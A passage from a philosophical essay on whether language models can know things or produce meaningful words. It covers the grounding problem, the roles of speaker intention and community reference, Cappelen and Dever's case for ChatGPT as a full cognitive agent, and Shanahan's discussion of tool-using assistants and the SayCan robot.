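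But some things still couldn't be learned from text alone. The lists of Othello moves fit a real board and its mirror image equally well, so nothing in them determines which corner is which. Likewise, a reader who had only text could learn that most people's hearts are on the left and that left is the opposite of right, but still couldn't work out which side the left is. You need some contact with the world to connect the whole structure to it, even if very little would be enough.

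How much this matters depends on what knowledge we are asking about. Someone who has worked out everything about left and right except which is which still knows a lot about them. The octopus story makes full understanding and no understanding look like the only options.

### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach Bender and Koller's conclusion with a different argument. Their first premise is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. Their second is that language models don't have the right kind of intentions. It follows that "Burundi is south of Rwanda" means nothing when a model produces it.

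Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though there is a bat in the window in the other sense of the word. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about.

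Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Only the speaker's intention decides. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks could have meant anything. Conventions give them their meanings, but only an intention can determine which convention applies. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain.

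The common reply is that a speaker can borrow meaning from a community. You can talk about Aristotle without having met him because you use his name as others do, and they got it through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen among those who say that a model's words could refer in this way. The people who wrote the sentences in a corpus used "Burundi" to refer to Burundi, and a model that learns the word from those sentences may also use it to refer to Burundi.

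Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing meaning from other speakers still leaves open what determines which meaning an ambiguous word has. If Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" and repeats it without knowing whether "bat" refers to the animal or the sports equipment, her report means whatever the first speaker intended. They think such cases are rare. A model composing a new sentence about a bat isn't repeating any particular speaker, and the community uses the word in both senses.

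This is a good objection to borrowing as a complete theory, but it works best for isolated sentences. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and then advises opening the window at dusk and wearing gloves. Its internal state presumably differed from the one that would have led to advice about a cricket match, and researchers could test this by altering the state, as they did with Texas and California. The state settles which bat the rest of the text concerns, as Sita's intention does in the example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it isn't an intention to communicate. They may be right, but then the second premise needs a defence that doesn't rely on ambiguity.

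Their conclusion is also a weaker objection to models having knowledge than it sounds. It concerns the sentences a model produces, while the question here is what the model has taken from sentences people wrote, whose meaning isn't in doubt. They accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

Even if a language model's words refer to things through the community that uses them, this would remove only one obstacle to knowledge and wouldn't show that the model knows anything about those things. A schoolchild who has heard only the name Aristotle can refer to Aristotle but knows almost nothing about him. If Nigel Richards, the Scrabble champion, who doesn't speak Spanish, recited a Spanish encyclopedia, his "Burundi" might well refer to the country, but reciting the entry wouldn't teach him where Burundi is.

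### What do people know only from words?

Nearly everything anyone knows about ancient Rome comes from text, or from people who got it from text. The same goes for most people's knowledge of Burundi. Even somebody blind from birth can learn from others that ripe bananas are yellow, that mixing red and yellow paint makes orange, and that curtains fade in the sun. It would be odd to say they don't know these things just because they have never seen a colour. So knowing about something can't require contact with it, or having the sense through which people usually detect it.

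Neither comparison fully matches the language model's situation. The reader of Roman history has never met Caesar, but has known people, seen knives and experienced betrayal. The blind person has handled bananas and curtains, and has stood in the sun. Both can ask questions when something puzzles them, and notice when an answer doesn't fit the rest of their experience. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, stress that humans learn language interactively and through several senses at once, while models depend on vastly more text.

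The comparison with blind people refutes the view that each piece of knowledge needs its own contact with the world, but it doesn't show whether a knower could manage with no contact at all. A person who can do without sight could perhaps also do without hearing, but nobody can point to a human who knows things from text and has never had contact with anything else. Every human being who has learned a language had a body, other people, and some sense through which to learn it.

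A blind person can know that bananas are yellow. Their other contact with the world lets them identify a banana and ask somebody about its colour, so they can use the sentence "bananas are yellow" and find out if it is wrong. A base model can't do either, but an assistant with a search tool or a camera may be able to.

### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge in the ordinary sense. They think philosophers have been far too cautious about this. They start from what they take to be plainly observable, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They then add assumptions about how mental states are connected, such as that whoever understands and answers a question has beliefs about its subject, and infer that ChatGPT has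 the other mental states too.

They argue partly by attacking the standard objections. Like Millière and Buckner, they deny that "it's autocomplete" implies "it's just autocomplete". They also argue that strange mistakes don't show that a system has no mind. Children make things up and walk off mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

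They call the remaining objections "games of lacks". A critic names something that knowledge requires, such as grounding, a body or justification, and says that models lack it. Schematically, the critic argues:

1. Whoever knows something has $X$.
2. Models don't have $X$.
3. So models don't know anything.

Anyone who is more confident that models know things than that they lack $X$ can accept the first premise and conclude that models have $X$. Cappelen and Dever use this kind of reversal. They hold that ChatGPT aims at truth, that it has evidence which justifies its beliefs, and that there is no problem about how its symbols get their meaning, and they advise readers to ignore the octopus thought experiment.

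The reversal is logically valid, but it is only as strong as the observation it starts from. "ChatGPT understands the question" already attributes a mind to ChatGPT. A neutral description would be that the text "Paris" appears after the question. Ned Block's machine, which looks up recorded replies, would produce the same text, and someone talking to it would also report that it understands the question. If that report can be mistaken about Block's machine, the observation about ChatGPT needs support from something other than conversation. Cappelen and Dever insist that they aren't functionalists, so they don't claim that having the right causal organisation is what makes something a mind. That makes it harder to see how they would distinguish ChatGPT from Block's machine.

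Freire and colleagues make a similar point in response to Cappelen and Dever, who say that the impression of talking to somebody fades quickly with ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, but persists with current models. They reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the impression is correct. A better imitation would produce a stronger impression whether or not the impression was correct. The argument about consistency seems right, but the one about accuracy is weaker, since people also lose track of what was said in long conversations.

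Cappelen and Dever are most persuasive on the burden of proof. Many critics treat it as obvious that lacking a body or intentions rules out knowledge, but few show that the same lack would rule out knowledge in an animal or a Martian. Millière and Buckner explain why such disputes last by distinguishing evidence about how developers build and train models from evidence about what the trained models do. If knowing by definition requires contact with the world, a description of the training settles whether a base model knows anything, and no experiment can change the answer. Otherwise, one has to examine the trained model.

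### Assistants that look things up

In 2022, Shanahan asked whether a chatbot that regularly checked Wikipedia and edited its weights to match would meet his requirement. He granted that it is more tempting to speak of such a system's beliefs, but he stopped short of doing so. When Alice looks up Burundi, he wrote, she does more than update a model of how English words are distributed, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world with others.

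Requiring a believer to be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence would be a new demand, because a system's ability to correct itself doesn't depend on its ancestry. Shared human life may explain why we trust each other's use of "know" so readily, as Shanahan puts it, without being a condition for knowing anything.

He is more convincing on the details of how a system is connected to the world. He warns that a model may identify a dog in a picture because it detects a kennel. It would then be right about many pictures without responding to the dog itself. He thinks it would be less problematic to speak of beliefs if the system checked its statements about images, perhaps by asking a person, and were trained further to stop making the false ones.

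Shanahan also discusses SayCan, a robot system from 2022. A language model rates how useful each possible action would be, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action is feasible. Suppose the task is to clean up a spill, and the model rates "find a sponge" at 0.6 and "find a cloth" at 0.3. The sensors detect a cloth but no sponge, so feasibility is 0.1 for the sponge and 0.9 for the cloth. If the system multiplies the two ratings, the sponge scores 0.06 and the cloth 0.27, so the sensor data overrides the model's text-based preference for the sponge. Shanahan points out that SayCan's use of language was very limited compared with a person's, and that its model had still learned language from text alone.

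Tools give assistants more contact with the world in some areas than in others. When an assistant writes a program, runs it, gets an error and repairs the program, it is checking its work against how the program behaves, which doesn't depend on what anybody has written about it. Shanahan's objection to BOT therefore no longer has much force for claims about code and calculations. A search for Burundi, however, returns more text, so the assistant still depends on the people who made the maps. Alice depends on them too, unless she travels there. She can weigh one source against another and change her mind, and an assistant that compares several pages and withdraws its first answer is doing at least some of that.

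But because the search doesn't change the weights, the assistant may make the same mistake in the next conversation, whereas Alice will probably remember. And the ability to check belongs to the whole assistant, including the search engine and the software around the model. An assistant that correctly looks up which country lies south of Rwanda may know the answer in a sense that Shanahan could accept, even if its model never saw the word "Burundi" in training.
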